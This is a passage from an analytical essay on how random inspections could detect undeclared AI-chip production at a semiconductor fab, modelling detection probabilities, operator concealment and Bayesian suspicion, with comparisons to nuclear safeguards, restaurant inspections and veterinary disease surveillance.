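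In a more recent paper, *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, Huber (2026) considers how inspection spacecraft could look for nuclear warheads hidden among the 7,852 working satellites of Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation. If they inspected a random tenth of the satellites over five years and recognised a warhead 90% of the time, each hidden warhead would have a 9% chance of being found. A state that hid five would have a 37% chance of having at least one found, which Huber thinks may be enough to deter it. Inspecting every satellite would raise the chance of finding any given warhead to 90%, but would take 69 inspection spacecraft instead of 17.

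### What the compounding formula assumes

The numbers of visits in the table depend on four assumptions.

- The violation is visible at every visit. This holds for a continuing violation but not for a short run, which may be over after one or two quarterly visits. IAEA planners allow for this. Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2021), in *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards*, calculate the chance of detecting misuse of a facility within the time that its traces last.

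- Visits are independent, so a miss on one visit doesn't make a miss on the next more likely. Random sampling takes care of bad luck in the draw, but not of a flaw that every visit shares, such as a test that never recognises a particular chip design.

- The per-visit probability is constant. In fact it starts lower, because illicit wafers take three months to build up. Ten wafers give 3.3% one month after the first illicit start, 6.5% after two months and 9.6% after three. Unequal probabilities are easy to handle, since the chances of escape still multiply. Bevill and colleagues do this for a diversion from two groups of uranium cylinders. Inspectors have a 2.6% chance of detecting it in one group and 8.8% in the other, which makes 11.2% overall. Visits that alternate between 5% and 15% do very slightly better than visits that are always at 10%.

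- The operator does not react. It keeps starting 200 illicit wafers a month whatever inspectors do, and it neither pauses before a visit nor moves wafers out of reach. This is the least realistic of the four.

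## How long an undeclared run stays visible

A continuing violation gives inspectors something to find at every visit, but a short run can be detected only during its visible window, the time when a visit could still find evidence of it. The window opens when the operator starts the first illicit wafer. If inspectors examine only wafers in process, it closes when the last illicit wafer leaves the fab. Visits outside the window cannot catch the run, however many there are.

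### One useful visit out of forty

The operator starts illicit wafers for two and a half months, and the last of them takes another three months to get through the fab, so the run is visible for five and a half months. Suppose it begins just after a quarterly visit. At the next visit, three months later, all 500 illicit wafers are in process. By the following visit, at six months, the last of them has been gone for two weeks, so only one visit takes place while the run is visible.

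At 10% per visit, inspectors therefore have about a 10% chance of catching this run, because they draw only ten of their 400 wafers while it is in the fab. The chance would reach 98.5% only if the run were there for all forty visits of the ten-year agreement. Even 10% is slightly too high, because the chance of detecting the short run at its peak is 8%.

If the operator makes one such run every year for ten years, inspectors have a 65% chance of catching at least one, or 57% using the more exact figure of 8% per run. The chance accumulates with each run rather than with each visit. At 8%, an operator that continued until caught would complete an average of 6.5 runs within the ten years, enough for about 130,000 working dies.

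### How the illicit share rises and falls

If inspectors came every month, five visits would fall inside the window. Assuming that each visit has a 10% chance of detecting the run gives an overall chance of 41%, almost twice the true figure. The illicit share of wafers stays below 1% and changes between visits as the operator starts new wafers and finished ones leave.

| Months after the first illicit start | Illicit wafers in process | Illicit share (f) | Chance of detection with ten wafers |
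|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.33% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.67% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 500 | 0.83% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 300 | 0.50% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.17% | 1.7% |

Together, the five visits have a 22% chance of catching the run. The five shares add up to 2.5%. Each illicit wafer spends three months in the fab, so it is there for three monthly visits, and 500 wafers make 1,500 appearances in a population of 60,000. In general,

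sum of illicit shares = (illicit wafers × months each spends in the fab) / (wafers in process × months between visits)

When the shares are small, the chance of catching the run is slightly less than this sum multiplied by the number of wafers tested per visit. With ten wafers per visit, the product is 25% and the exact chance is 22%.

For quarterly visits, the shares add up to 0.83%. If the run starts later, two visits can fall inside the window instead of one, but their shares are smaller and the total is the same, because each wafer is in the fab for only one visit.

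### Going slowly

The formula doesn't contain the length of the run. An operator could spread the same 500 wafers over two years, starting one lot of 25 about every five weeks. About 62 illicit wafers would then be in process at a time, and ten wafers tested at a monthly visit would have a 1% chance of including one of them. But the run would stay visible for 27 months, long enough for 26 visits. The shares at those visits again add up to 2.5%, so the overall chance of detection is still 22%.

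Going slowly therefore barely lowers the operator's chance of being caught over the whole period, but it does delay detection. With monthly visits, inspectors have a 22% chance of catching the fast run within six months of its first wafer start, compared with 5% for the slow run. Going slowly also delays the operator's output, since the slow run has yielded only about 2,500 working dies after six months.

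The two runs also differ in what the operator keeps if inspectors catch it. About three-quarters of the chance of catching the fast run comes from the first three visits, before any illicit wafers have left. When inspectors catch the slow run, they do so after 13 or 14 months on average, and by then enough wafers have left for nearly 9,000 working dies. A slow run suits an operator that can wait two years for its chips and wants to be sure of keeping some of them.

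### Rushing wafers through

An operator could improve its odds of avoiding detection by moving illicit wafers through the fab faster than the rest. Foundries already sell faster processing. Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* puts the normal time for fabrication and packaging at TSMC at around four to six months, except for "hot lots", for which customers pay large premiums. These orders make up about 10% of TSMC's production and cost up to double the normal price, according to a JPMorgan report cited by Fudzilla (2025).

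If rushing halved an illicit wafer's time in the fab, it would also halve the sum of the shares, and the average chance of catching the short run with quarterly visits would fall from 8% to about 4%. The window would shrink to four months, and a smaller run could fit between two visits.

Inspectors could respond by sampling more wafers from rush lots. If a tenth of the wafers started at the imaginary fab were rush wafers that took half the usual time, about 3,000 of them would be in process, and 300 of those would be illicit at the peak of the run. Inspectors who drew three wafers from the rush lots at that point would have a 27% chance of picking at least one illicit wafer. They would need to know which lots are actually moving fast, regardless of the priority the operator has entered in its software.

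A longer cycle time for every wafer would make little difference to the chance of detection. Three months may be too short for the newest processes. According to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*, TSMC expected its first 3-nanometre wafers to enter volume production in the second half of 2022 but to bring in revenue only in early 2023, and its chief executive gave cycle time as the reason. With a four-month cycle, the short run would be visible for six and a half months, but the fab would hold 80,000 wafers instead of 60,000. The average chance of catching the run with quarterly visits that each check ten wafers would therefore stay at 8%.

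### How nuclear inspectors plan for a short window

Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty when they look for misuse, or undeclared work at a declared facility. The IAEA checks for it by inspecting at random dates and times, with little notice to the site. Krieger and colleagues derive the probability that inspectors detect misuse within T days of its start, where T is how long the signs of it last. They also derive the probability that inspectors visit a given facility at least once a year.

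At the imaginary fab, where T is five and a half months, one visit a year on a random date would meet the requirement of a yearly visit but have only a 2% chance of catching a short run that year. The visit would have a 46% chance of falling inside the run's window. Even then, the illicit share would usually be below its peak, and a sample of ten wafers would have an average chance of 4.4% of revealing the run.

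Krieger and colleagues recommend choosing the rule for drawing inspection dates that gives the highest detection probability, unless the inspectorate has other constraints, such as a limit on the number of inspections or a wish to be as unpredictable as possible. Finding the best rule is difficult because planners must search among whole schemes for scheduling visits instead of adjusting a single number. Krieger and colleagues also present TRIPS, prototype software for this kind of planning.

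Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, work through an example at a uranium enrichment plant. They suppose that an operator has understated the plant's capacity by 20% and uses the hidden part to enrich undeclared uranium. It would need 19 days to produce a significant quantity, and the undeclared cylinders would be attached to the plant throughout. The operator would not risk this during the 14-day annual stocktaking, which leaves 351 days. One random inspection has a 19 in 351 chance of falling inside the window, so r inspections have a chance of

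1 − (1 − 19/351)^r

The IAEA's goal for low-enriched uranium was a 50% chance of detection within a year, which takes 13 inspections. By the same formula, a 90% chance would take 42. The calculation assumes inspectors who arrive during the 19 days always find the undeclared cylinders. Boyer and colleagues propose video cameras to record any attempt to remove cylinders once the operator learns an inspection is coming.

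A violator at this plant would be easier to catch if it worked more slowly, because the run would last longer and an inspector who arrives in time finds the cylinders at either speed. With half as much hidden capacity, it would need about 37 days, and seven inspections would be enough for a 50% chance of catching it. A slower run at the fab also stays visible longer, but inspectors who sample ten wafers are less likely to pick an illicit one on each visit, and the two effects cancel.

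Real plants also receive and ship material unevenly. *Detection probabilities for random inspection in variable flow situations* (1994), a study from Brookhaven National Laboratory, calculates how likely random inspections are to detect a violation at nuclear fuel factories with realistic delivery schedules. The chance depends on how often inspectors come, how much they check and how long each type of material stays on site. The time an undeclared run stays visible in a fab would vary in the same way, since some lots wait much longer in queues than others.

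### Holding material for inspectors

An agreement can lengthen the detection window by requiring the operator to hold material before using or shipping it. Boyer and colleagues calculate several combinations of inspection frequency and holding time that give about a 50% chance of detecting falsified cylinders. Six inspections a year would require holding each cylinder for 32 days, 10 would require 20 days, 14 would require 14 days, and 18 would require 11 days. In each case, the number of inspections multiplied by the holding time is about 200 days. They favour 10 to 14 inspections a year, because an operator would resist longer holds and the IAEA would not want to make more trips.

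In 1993, the IAEA tested a holding rule at a Westinghouse plant in South Carolina that makes fuel assemblies for nuclear reactors. Each finished assembly was supposed to stay available for inspection for seven days, later reduced to four. *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) reports that inspectors arrived unannounced eight times in six months. But about 40% of assemblies stayed available for seven days or fewer, and about 20% for four or fewer, because the plant needed to pack them. A fab whose customers pay double for speed would be under similar pressure to release its products early.

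Holding also helps less at a fab than at these nuclear plants. Boyer and colleagues mostly assume a 60 to 80% chance that inspectors select a falsified cylinder if it is on site, so detection depends mainly on whether the cylinder is still there when they arrive. Fab inspectors test only ten wafers out of thousands, and a longer hold adds legal wafers to the stock as well as illicit ones.

If the fab had to keep one wafer from every lot for a year after completion, it would lose 4% of its output and have 9,600 wafers in store, 20 of them (0.21%) from the short run. Inspectors who tested 40 stored wafers once a year would have an 8% chance of catching the run, the same as with quarterly visits that test ten wafers in process.

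The store would still have two advantages. Inspectors would not miss a run just because the operator rushed it through between visits, and every stored wafer would carry its full pattern, which makes an AI chip easier to recognise. The wafers would also last for years. onsemi, an American chipmaker, allows finished wafers to be stored for 36 months at controlled temperature and humidity, and separated dies for 24 months. Those limits apply to products that still have to work, whereas a wafer kept as evidence only has to keep its pattern, so it should remain useful for longer.

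An operator can't turn a finished AI chip into a phone chip, but it can put a different wafer in the store of retained wafers. If the rule were to keep the first wafer of each lot, the operator could make that one a genuine phone wafer and make AI chips on the other 24. Inspectors would need a sealed device that picks the wafer at random once the lot is finished, and seals on the store. Even then, a lot that never reached selection would leave no wafer in the store.

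### Production records

Paper and computer records outlast the wafers by years. Lot histories are the most useful, because they show which steps each batch went through and when. Texas Instruments' *General Quality Guidelines* (2023) describe recording each lot's completion of each process step, and keeping lot histories for automotive products for 15 years. Much of that length is due to the automotive market. Amkor's *Unit Level Traceability for Automotive Customers* (2019) gives at least 15 years for automotive customers and five for commercial ones. Amkor packages chips and does not make wafers, but its five-year figure is probably the better guide to phone and AI chips. Five years would cover the short run and about the next nineteen quarterly visits.

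The weakness of fab records is that the operator writes them. If the operator enters a production lot of AI chips as phone chips on the first day, the records will still show a complete, consistent history of phone chips five years later. Keeping a false record longer does not make it more likely to expose the violation.

Sealing the records prevents the operator from rewriting them once it knows what inspectors will check. The Westinghouse test used a "mailbox", a computer in a sealed metal box with its keyboard locked inside. Staff entered data by disk every day, could not alter earlier entries, and also faxed the data to the IAEA in Vienna. They made about 80% of the later entries on assemblies within a day of the event, and most of the rest after a weekend. Fishbone and colleagues list three conditions for drawing conclusions from a random sample in such a system: every item must be available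 for selection, the operator must declare items before knowing which ones inspectors will choose, and it must not alter them afterwards.

With a mailbox at the fab, the operator would have to submit a false description of each illicit lot within a day or so and could not change it later. Inspectors could then compare that description with the wafer, the number of phone chips that reached the customer, or machine logs. Without other evidence to compare it with, they would not detect a false description submitted on time.

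### Tool logs

A fab's machines produce their own records, which are harder to falsify convincingly. A lithography machine would have used different masks and a different die layout for AI chips than for phone chips. The lot would also have passed through many other machines, each with its own sensors. To support the false description, the operator would have to alter all these logs consistently, or copy in logs from a real phone lot and hide the duplication.

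The raw sensor logs disappear much sooner than lot histories. Semiconductor Engineering's *Too Much Fab And Test Data, Low Utilization* describes a fab with about 500 machines that processes 100,000 wafers a quarter, where the sensor data runs to petabytes and is very expensive to keep. yieldWerx, which sells data software to chipmakers, reports that engineers commonly keep raw sensor data in fast storage for three months and may archive summaries for longer. Individual fabs may keep their data for different periods.

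If the fab kept the logs of each step for three months, traces of the short run would remain for up to eight and a half months after the first illicit start, three months longer than the wafers. If the run began just after a visit, two quarterly visits would then fall inside that window instead of one. An agreement could require longer storage, and a sealed computer could keep a short digital fingerprint of each day's logs so that inspectors could detect later changes. The fingerprint would not reveal data that the operator had falsified before the computer received it.

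Missing logs would be hard to use as evidence of a violation, because an operator that had deleted the logs of 20 lots could blame an ordinary computer fault. Semiconductor Engineering reports that some of the industry's data is "dirty" or lacks the context needed to trace it, and that companies never look at an estimated 80% or more of what they collect.

Inspectors could avoid some of these problems by installing their own sensors. Jarman and Smith (2016), in *Combining Inspection and Unattended Monitoring*, compare equipment that runs without an inspector present with traditional sampling of nuclear material. They express both as detection probabilities over time and show that these are fairly easy to combine. If sensors on the lithography machines had a 20% chance of catching the short run, independently of the quarterly visits, the combined chance would be about 26%, compared with 8%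 for the visits alone. How long the run stayed visible would matter less for the sensors, since they would be in place when the operator exposed the wafers.

### Finished chips

The chips themselves last longest, and nobody can fake a record of chips that inspectors have in their hands. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, notes that sellers usually deliver declared AI chips weeks or months after the main components were made. Inspections of packaging plants and warehouses could therefore detect an undeclared run after its chips have left the fab.

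But an operator hiding AI chips would have little reason to leave them in a declared warehouse. It could send the finished wafers straight to an undeclared packaging line, and inspectors at the declared line would see nothing unusual. The Huawei teardown showed that a laboratory can still determine a chip's origin long after it leaves the fab, but no schedule of inspections can guarantee that an outside laboratory will get a chip to examine.

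### Evidence that outlasts the deadline

Keeping evidence for years also does little to meet a six-month detection deadline. Krieger and Avenhaus (2018), in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, count a late inspection as a complete failure, just like one that misses the violation. This is too strict for the fab if the aim is deterrence, because a state may still fear exposure after its chips are running. But late exposure is a weaker threat because the state would keep the gain from its chips. Even certain exposure would then deter it only if the penalty were larger than the gain.

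Checking an old record again does not give inspectors a new chance to detect a violation. A false lot history stays the same between visits, so inspectors who accepted it on the first visit would probably accept it on the twentieth.

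## Why repeated visits can miss the same thing

The 98.5% chance of catching a continuing violation in forty visits assumes that the visits are independent, so that one miss does not make the next more likely. Two independent visits that each have a 90% chance of missing the violation will both miss it 81% of the time. But if whatever causes one visit to miss the violation always causes the other to miss it too, both will miss it 90% of the time, and the second visit does not improve the chance of detection.

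Random sampling makes the draws independent, but much else about a visit stays the same from one to the next. The operator can move all 24 illicit lots into the same closed area each time, and a test that cannot recognise the chip design in those lots will fail on every visit. If the operator has left the illicit lots off the list that inspectors sample from, it will probably leave them off the next list too. Inspectors who know the building may look in the same places and accept the same explanations.

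### A concealment that always works

Suppose there is a probability c that the operator's concealment defeats every visit. Otherwise, each visit has a chance p of finding the violation, independently of the others. The cumulative detection probability after k visits is then

(1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]

The part in square brackets is the formula for independent visits. It approaches 1 as the visits add up, so the whole expression can never exceed 1 − c. If c is 20% and p is 10%, forty visits give a 79% chance of detection, and no number of visits gives more than 80%. A 90% target is unreachable if c is 10% or more. If c is 5%, reaching it takes 28 visits, compared with 22 if c is zero.

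Larger samples don't raise the limit. If inspectors tested twenty wafers instead of ten on each of the forty visits, the chance of detection would rise only from 79% to just under 80%.

### When nobody knows the per-visit chance

A concealment may also work only partly, and planners would not know how well. They might estimate p at 10% when it is really 3% or 25%. Analysts often describe uncertainty about a probability with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters set its average and spread. Beta(1, 9) has an average of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and a density of 9(1 − p)⁸, so low values are more likely than high ones. It gives a 37% chance that p is below 5% and a 13% chance that it is above 20%. Planners might be about this uncertain after a trial in which inspectors found one of ten planted violations.

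For a given p, the chance of missing the violation k times is (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging this over the distribution gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ × 9(1 − p)⁸ dp = 9/(9 + k)

The first visit still has a 10% chance of detecting the violation, but reaching a 90% chance overall now takes 81 visits instead of 22, or more than twenty years at one visit per quarter. Forty visits give an 82% chance.

| Visits | Independent visits, p = 10% | 20% chance that the concealment always works | p uncertain, 10% on average |
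|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 22 | 90% | 72% | 71% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 79% | 82% |
| 81 | 99.98% | 80% | 90% |

Uncertainty slows the compounding in the same way that variation among fabs would. If a hundred fabs all had a continuing violation but hid it with different degrees of skill, the early visits would mostly catch the operators who hid it badly. The remaining fabs would increasingly be those with good concealment, so each further visit would have a smaller chance of success than the one before. With Beta(1, 9), the chance that the next visit succeeds after k misses is 1/(10 + k), which falls from 10% at the first visit to 5% after ten misses and 2% after forty. A long series of visits that find nothing is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than the independent-visits formula implies.

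Uncertainty about p lowers the overall chance of detection because a fab with a low p on one visit will also have a low p on the next. If p instead took a new random value at every visit, with an average of 10%, forty visits would still give a 98.5% chance of detecting the violation.

Planners could reduce the uncertainty with more trials. If inspectors found 10 of 100 planted violations, the estimate of p would still be 10%, but 40 visits would give a 97% chance of detection, and 25 would be enough for 90%. However, the trials would test only the tricks that planners had thought of.

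### Inspectors who return to the same place

Much of the evidence on repeated inspections comes from restaurants, because health departments inspect them in large numbers and record which inspector went where. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, analysed 426,831 unannounced inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants by 358 inspectors, using state data from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 9.4 violations on average, 27% more than the 7.4 reported by inspectors who had been there before.

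To rule out the possibility that the state had sent new inspectors to the dirtiest restaurants, Jin and Lee used retirements and new hires in each district to isolate changes of inspector that had nothing to do with the restaurant. The gap remained. They suggest that restaurants learn what their inspector cares about and concentrate on that, and that inspectors search everywhere on a first visit but later return to the places where they found problems. After allowing for differences between inspectors, they find that an inspector new to the restaurant still reports 13 to 18% more violations than one on a second visit. They attribute about half to two-thirds of the original gap to attention.

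Nearly all of the decline happens between an inspector's first and second visits. The gap between new and returning inspectors also grows with the number of visits the previous inspector made. New inspectors reported 32% more critical violations than returning inspectors when the previous inspector had made one to three visits, and 52% more when the previous inspector had made seven to nine.

In a fab, the habit of returning to known trouble spots would make repeated inspections less independent. An inspector who finds nothing wrong in one storage area, and so barely looks there on the next visit, is likely to miss the same lots twice.

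Counts of violations are an imperfect measure, because a restaurant that fixes what the inspector found will have fewer of them next time. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, looked instead at product recalls in the medical device industry, whose plants are more like fabs than kitchens are. The risk of a later recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third, regardless of what the inspection had found. Inspection results predicted future recalls less reliably as the investigator got to know the plant. The evidence for third visits is thinner, since they make up only 171 of the study's 4,767 inspections. Siemsen suggests in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that familiarity with an investigator may allow a plant to relax its standards, which would mean that part of the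 extra risk comes from the plant's behaviour rather than the investigator's.

An inspector's schedule has a smaller effect. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) examines food-safety inspections in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. The data covered 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors, according to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations*. An earlier version, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), reports that inspectors cited about 3% fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day, and 5% fewer when an inspection risked making them work late. They also cited 1.5% more for every violation they had found at the previous establishment, perhaps because a bad result made them more alert.

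A fab visit might well fill a whole day, so inspectors' fatigue would matter mainly within the visit. If every tour ended in the same storage area late in the afternoon, that area would get the least careful check each time, and the operator could learn to hide violations there. Inspectors can avoid this by randomising their route. They would also rarely have a recent find at another fab to keep them alert, because there are few fabs and most would presumably comply. Planted wafers could help with this.

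### Establishments that see the inspector coming

Many casinos, hotels and shopping malls in Las Vegas have several restaurants, and a health inspector often checks more than one on the same trip. The first restaurant gets no warning, but the others have an average of 84 minutes between the inspector's arrival in the building and their own inspection. In *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, Makofske (2020) compared each restaurant's results when it was inspected first with its results when it was not, using 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants. Restaurants received 21% more penalty points and 31% more critical violations when they were inspected first.

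The difference was mostly in violations that staff can correct quickly. Inspectors found 26% more lapses in procedures such as handwashing when a restaurant was inspected first, but only 5% more problems such as faulty plumbing or pests, which staff can't fix in an hour.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona switched to prearranged video inspections for hospitals, nursing homes and similar places, while most other establishments still had unannounced visits. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compared 619 establishments that switched with 13,660 that did not. Inspectors could miss some violations over video, so Makofske first looked at five that staff had to disprove on camera with a thermometer or test strips. Video inspections found 53% fewer of these. The drop appeared at the first video inspection and disappeared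 when unannounced visits resumed.

Video inspections found 39% fewer violations in total than earlier visits had. The first unannounced visit afterwards found 25% more than before the pandemic, which suggests that the establishments had become less careful. A fab operator that knows it can defeat a series of visits might similarly commit violations it would otherwise not have risked.

A fab operator with a few hours' warning cannot turn a half-finished AI chip into a phone chip, but it can move carriers to a closed area or edit the list of lots. Warning therefore helps the operator hide a violation but not end it. If every visit comes with the same warning, the operator can use the same hiding place each time.

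The percentages from these studies should not be applied to fabs. The average Florida inspection found 7.9 violations, many of them probably due to carelessness, whereas fab inspectors would be looking for one rare violation that the operator was deliberately hiding. They would also choose wafers by random number and test them with instruments, so inattention would matter less, though tired or overfamiliar inspectors could still check seals, carrier counts and the sampling list carelessly. Familiarity and advance warning reduced what restaurant inspectors found by between about a tenth and a half, but deliberate concealment in a fab could prevent inspectors from finding the violation at all.

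### One set of fakes for two checks

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three defendants in the 2026 Super Micro indictment staged thousands of replica servers, including some in a warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. They allegedly reused some of the same replicas for a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce.

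One of the three has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Another denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Prosecutors did not charge the manufacturer.

The auditors and the government inspectors came from different organisations, so a rule requiring new inspectors for each check would have made no difference. The same replicas could work for both checks because each involved looking at servers in a warehouse. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded people preparing the replicas, and better replicas would not have removed that evidence.

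### Raising the chance or making visits less alike

Some remedies raise p, so the chance of detection approaches its limit of 1 − c in fewer visits. Others make the visits less alike, which raises the limit because the operator has to defeat several methods instead of one.

Rotating inspectors mostly raises p. Jin and Lee simulated assigning restaurant inspectors at random, which raised the share of inspections done by newcomers from 27% to over 80%. The simulated inspectors found 11 to 18% more violations, mainly because newcomers pay more attention. If p at the fab rose by 18%, from 10% to 11.8%, a 90% chance of detection would take 19 visits instead of 22. Making every restaurant inspector as strict as the strictest one would have increased violations found by 12 to 17 times as much as rotation did. But identically trained inspectors would also have the same blind spots.

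Ball and colleagues recommend rotating inspectors at device plants too. At a fab, rotation would expose the company's trade secrets to more outsiders. New inspectors would also be less likely to notice that something had changed since the last visit. A team could combine one returning inspector with several new ones.

Changing the test between visits makes them less alike, which can help even if the new test is worse. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the operator's concealment defeats a test completely, and that otherwise the test has a 10% chance of detecting the violation on each visit. Using it on all forty visits gives a 79% chance of detection. If inspectors alternate it with a second test that is equally good and fails independently, the chance rises to 91%, because the concealment has only a 4% chance of defeating both. Even if the second test has only a 5% chance of detection per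 visit when the concealment doesn't defeat it, alternating gives 86%.

The gain from adding tests depends on the tests failing for different reasons. Two microscopes that measure die size could both miss an AI chip with small dies. An operator would find it harder to defeat both a microscope and a check of which masks the lithography machines have loaded.

Checking the sampling list against independent records can both raise p and expose illicit lots that sampling from the list would never reach. If the operator has deleted half of the illicit lots, restoring them raises p from 4.9% to 9.6%. If it has deleted all of them, no sample from the list can include an illicit wafer until another record exposes the omission.

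Good independent records are hard to find. For exported chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing the stock on site with licence applications and export filings. But these show how much a company has received in total, not what it holds today. They also note that people can forge documents, and expect paper checks alone to work only against violators of low or moderate sophistication. At a fab, suppliers' records of blank wafers would not help, because the illicit wafers are part of the declared total. Mask orders would be more useful if an outside company made the masks.

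Avellar and Grunewald also describe random return requests, in which a chip's owner must send back selected chips at short notice. They rate this method as highly effective, though it is untried. Fab inspectors could similarly send randomly chosen wafers to an outside laboratory, where the operator could not stage the examination. This would not work for a closed area, because inspectors would need access to the wafers. A sealed counter at the area's entrance could instead record how many wafer carriers went in before each visit, without revealing anything about the process inside.

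## What clean visits say about compliance

If each of ten visits has a 10% chance of finding a continuing violation, the chance that at least one finds it is 65%. Suppose all ten are clean visits, meaning that inspectors find nothing wrong. To work out how likely the fab is to be cheating, they also need to know how likely cheating was before the visits began, because the 65% applies only to a fab that is cheating.

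Suppose 50 of 1,000 fabs like the illustrative one have a continuing violation. Over ten visits to each fab, inspectors catch about 33 of the 50. Of the 967 fabs with a clean record, 17, or 1.8%, are still in violation. If 300 of the 1,000 had been in violation at the start, 105 of the 805 fabs with a clean record, or 13%, would still be in violation after the same number of visits.

Suspicion is the probability that a violation is under way, given everything found so far. It measures how much assurance of compliance is still missing, while the cumulative detection probability measures the risk of discovery. Huber makes a similar distinction for treaty inspections, which give other states some assurance and also expose a potential violator to that risk.

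### Bayes' rule for a clean visit

The calculation is easiest with odds, which divide the probability that something is true by the probability that it is false. A suspicion of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the chance of the new evidence if the fab is cheating, divided by its chance if the fab is compliant. A cheating fab passes a visit with probability 1 − p. A compliant fab always passes, leaving false alarms aside. So

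odds after a clean visit = odds before it × (1 − p)

If each visit has a 10% chance of detecting an existing violation, one clean visit lowers the estimated probability of a violation from 5% to 4.5%. Ten clean visits lower it to 1.8%, 22 to 0.5% and 40 to 0.08%. If there is a 20% chance that the operator's concealment defeats every visit, the probability cannot fall below about 1%, however many visits are clean.

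These figures apply only to a violation of the assumed size. If the operator had 60 illicit wafers in process instead of 600, a sample of ten wafers would have about a 1% chance of including one. Ten clean visits would then lower suspicion of this smaller violation from 5% to 4.5%, the same reduction that one clean visit gives for the larger violation.

### Violations that begin between visits

So far we have assumed that the operator either has been cheating since before the first visit or will never cheat. Over a ten-year agreement, a compliant operator might start cheating later. The start rate, h, is the chance that a compliant fab begins a violation between one visit and the next. The estimated chance that the fab is in violation falls after each clean visit, then rises until the next one because a violation may have begun in the meantime.

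Let s be the suspicion just before a visit. If the visit is clean, Bayes' rule gives

s′ = s(1 − p) / (1 − sp)

During the interval that follows, a fab that is still compliant begins a violation with probability h, so suspicion just before the next visit is

s″ = s′ + (1 − s′)h

With p = 10% and h = 0.5%, a suspicion of 5% falls to 4.5% after a clean visit and returns to 5% by the next one. This repeats after every clean visit.

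To see why, follow the probability that the fab is compliant. After a clean visit it is (1 − s)/(1 − sp), and a compliant fab stays compliant until the next visit with probability 1 − h. Therefore

1 − s″ = (1 − s) × (1 − h)/(1 − sp)

Suspicion stays the same when the last fraction equals 1, which requires sp = h, or

s = h/p

If suspicion is above h/p, the fraction is greater than 1, so the probability of compliance rises and suspicion falls. If suspicion is below h/p, it rises. Suspicion cannot cross h/p, because a higher suspicion before one visit gives a higher suspicion before the next. If h is smaller than p, suspicion therefore settles at h/p from any starting point below 100%. If h is larger than p, suspicion climbs towards 100% even though every visit is clean.

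If 50 of the 1,000 fabs are cheating, a round of visits catches five of them. Before the next round, about five of the 950 compliant fabs start to cheat, so the share of cheats among fabs with a clean record stays at about 5%.

Suspicion can settle at 5% despite the 98.5% chance of detection over forty visits because that figure applies only to a violation present for all forty. A violation that begins a year before the agreement ends is present for only four visits, which have a 34% chance of finding it. Once suspicion has settled at 5%, nearly two-thirds of it comes from violations that would have begun in the last two and a half years.

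The visits are still worth making, because without them suspicion would rise from 5% to 22% over the ten years. But a long clean record is mostly evidence about the past, and it quickly loses value if the operator's circumstances change. Suppose a political crisis after ten clean years raises the start rate from 0.5% to 5% a quarter. Suspicion would reach 9% by the next visit and 19% a year into the crisis, even if every visit in between were clean.

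Only a higher p or a lower h reduces the level at which suspicion settles. Testing 69 wafers per visit instead of ten raises p to 50% and lowers that level from 5% to 1%. Monthly visits of ten wafers would lower it to about 1.7%, because the operator has only a third as long to start a violation between visits. Quarterly visits of 30 wafers would do almost as well, at 1.9%. (Both figures ignore the three months that illicit wafers take to build up.)

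Clean visits provide even less evidence about short runs that have already ended. If the fab had a 0.5% chance of beginning a short run each quarter, the chance of at least one run in ten years would be 18% before considering any inspection results. Each run would get about one visit, which would have an 8% chance of catching it. Forty clean visits would therefore lower the chance that a run had taken place from 18% to only 17%.

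### How veterinarians show that a disease is absent

Animal health authorities face the same problem when a country wants to show that its livestock are free of an infection, usually so that it can trade. They have tested many animals, found no infection, and must decide how much that proves. Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007) set out the now-standard method in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*. Their "scenario tree" assigns a probability to each step by which surveillance would detect an infection. Combining these probabilities gives the chance that surveillance detects the infection in a given period if it is present at an assumed prevalence.

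That chance corresponds to p, and the assumed prevalence, or "design prevalence", corresponds to f. At the end of each period without a detection, analysts update the probability of infection by Bayes' rule and then add the probability that the disease has newly entered the country, which corresponds to h. The method has spread to wildlife and human diseases. The statistical package epiR includes a function that calculates the level at which confidence settles. In one of its examples, surveillance has a 60% chance per year of detecting a disease that has a 2% chance per year of arriving, and confidence that the country is free of the disease levels off at 98.6% after nine years.

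That figure applies just after a clean round. Just before the next round, the probability of infection is h/p, or 3.3%, so confidence is 96.7%. Confidence falls further between rounds when disease is introduced more often. In another epiR example, with a 10% annual chance of introduction, surveillance needs a 69% chance of detection to reach 95% confidence after each clean round. By the next round, confidence falls to about 86%.

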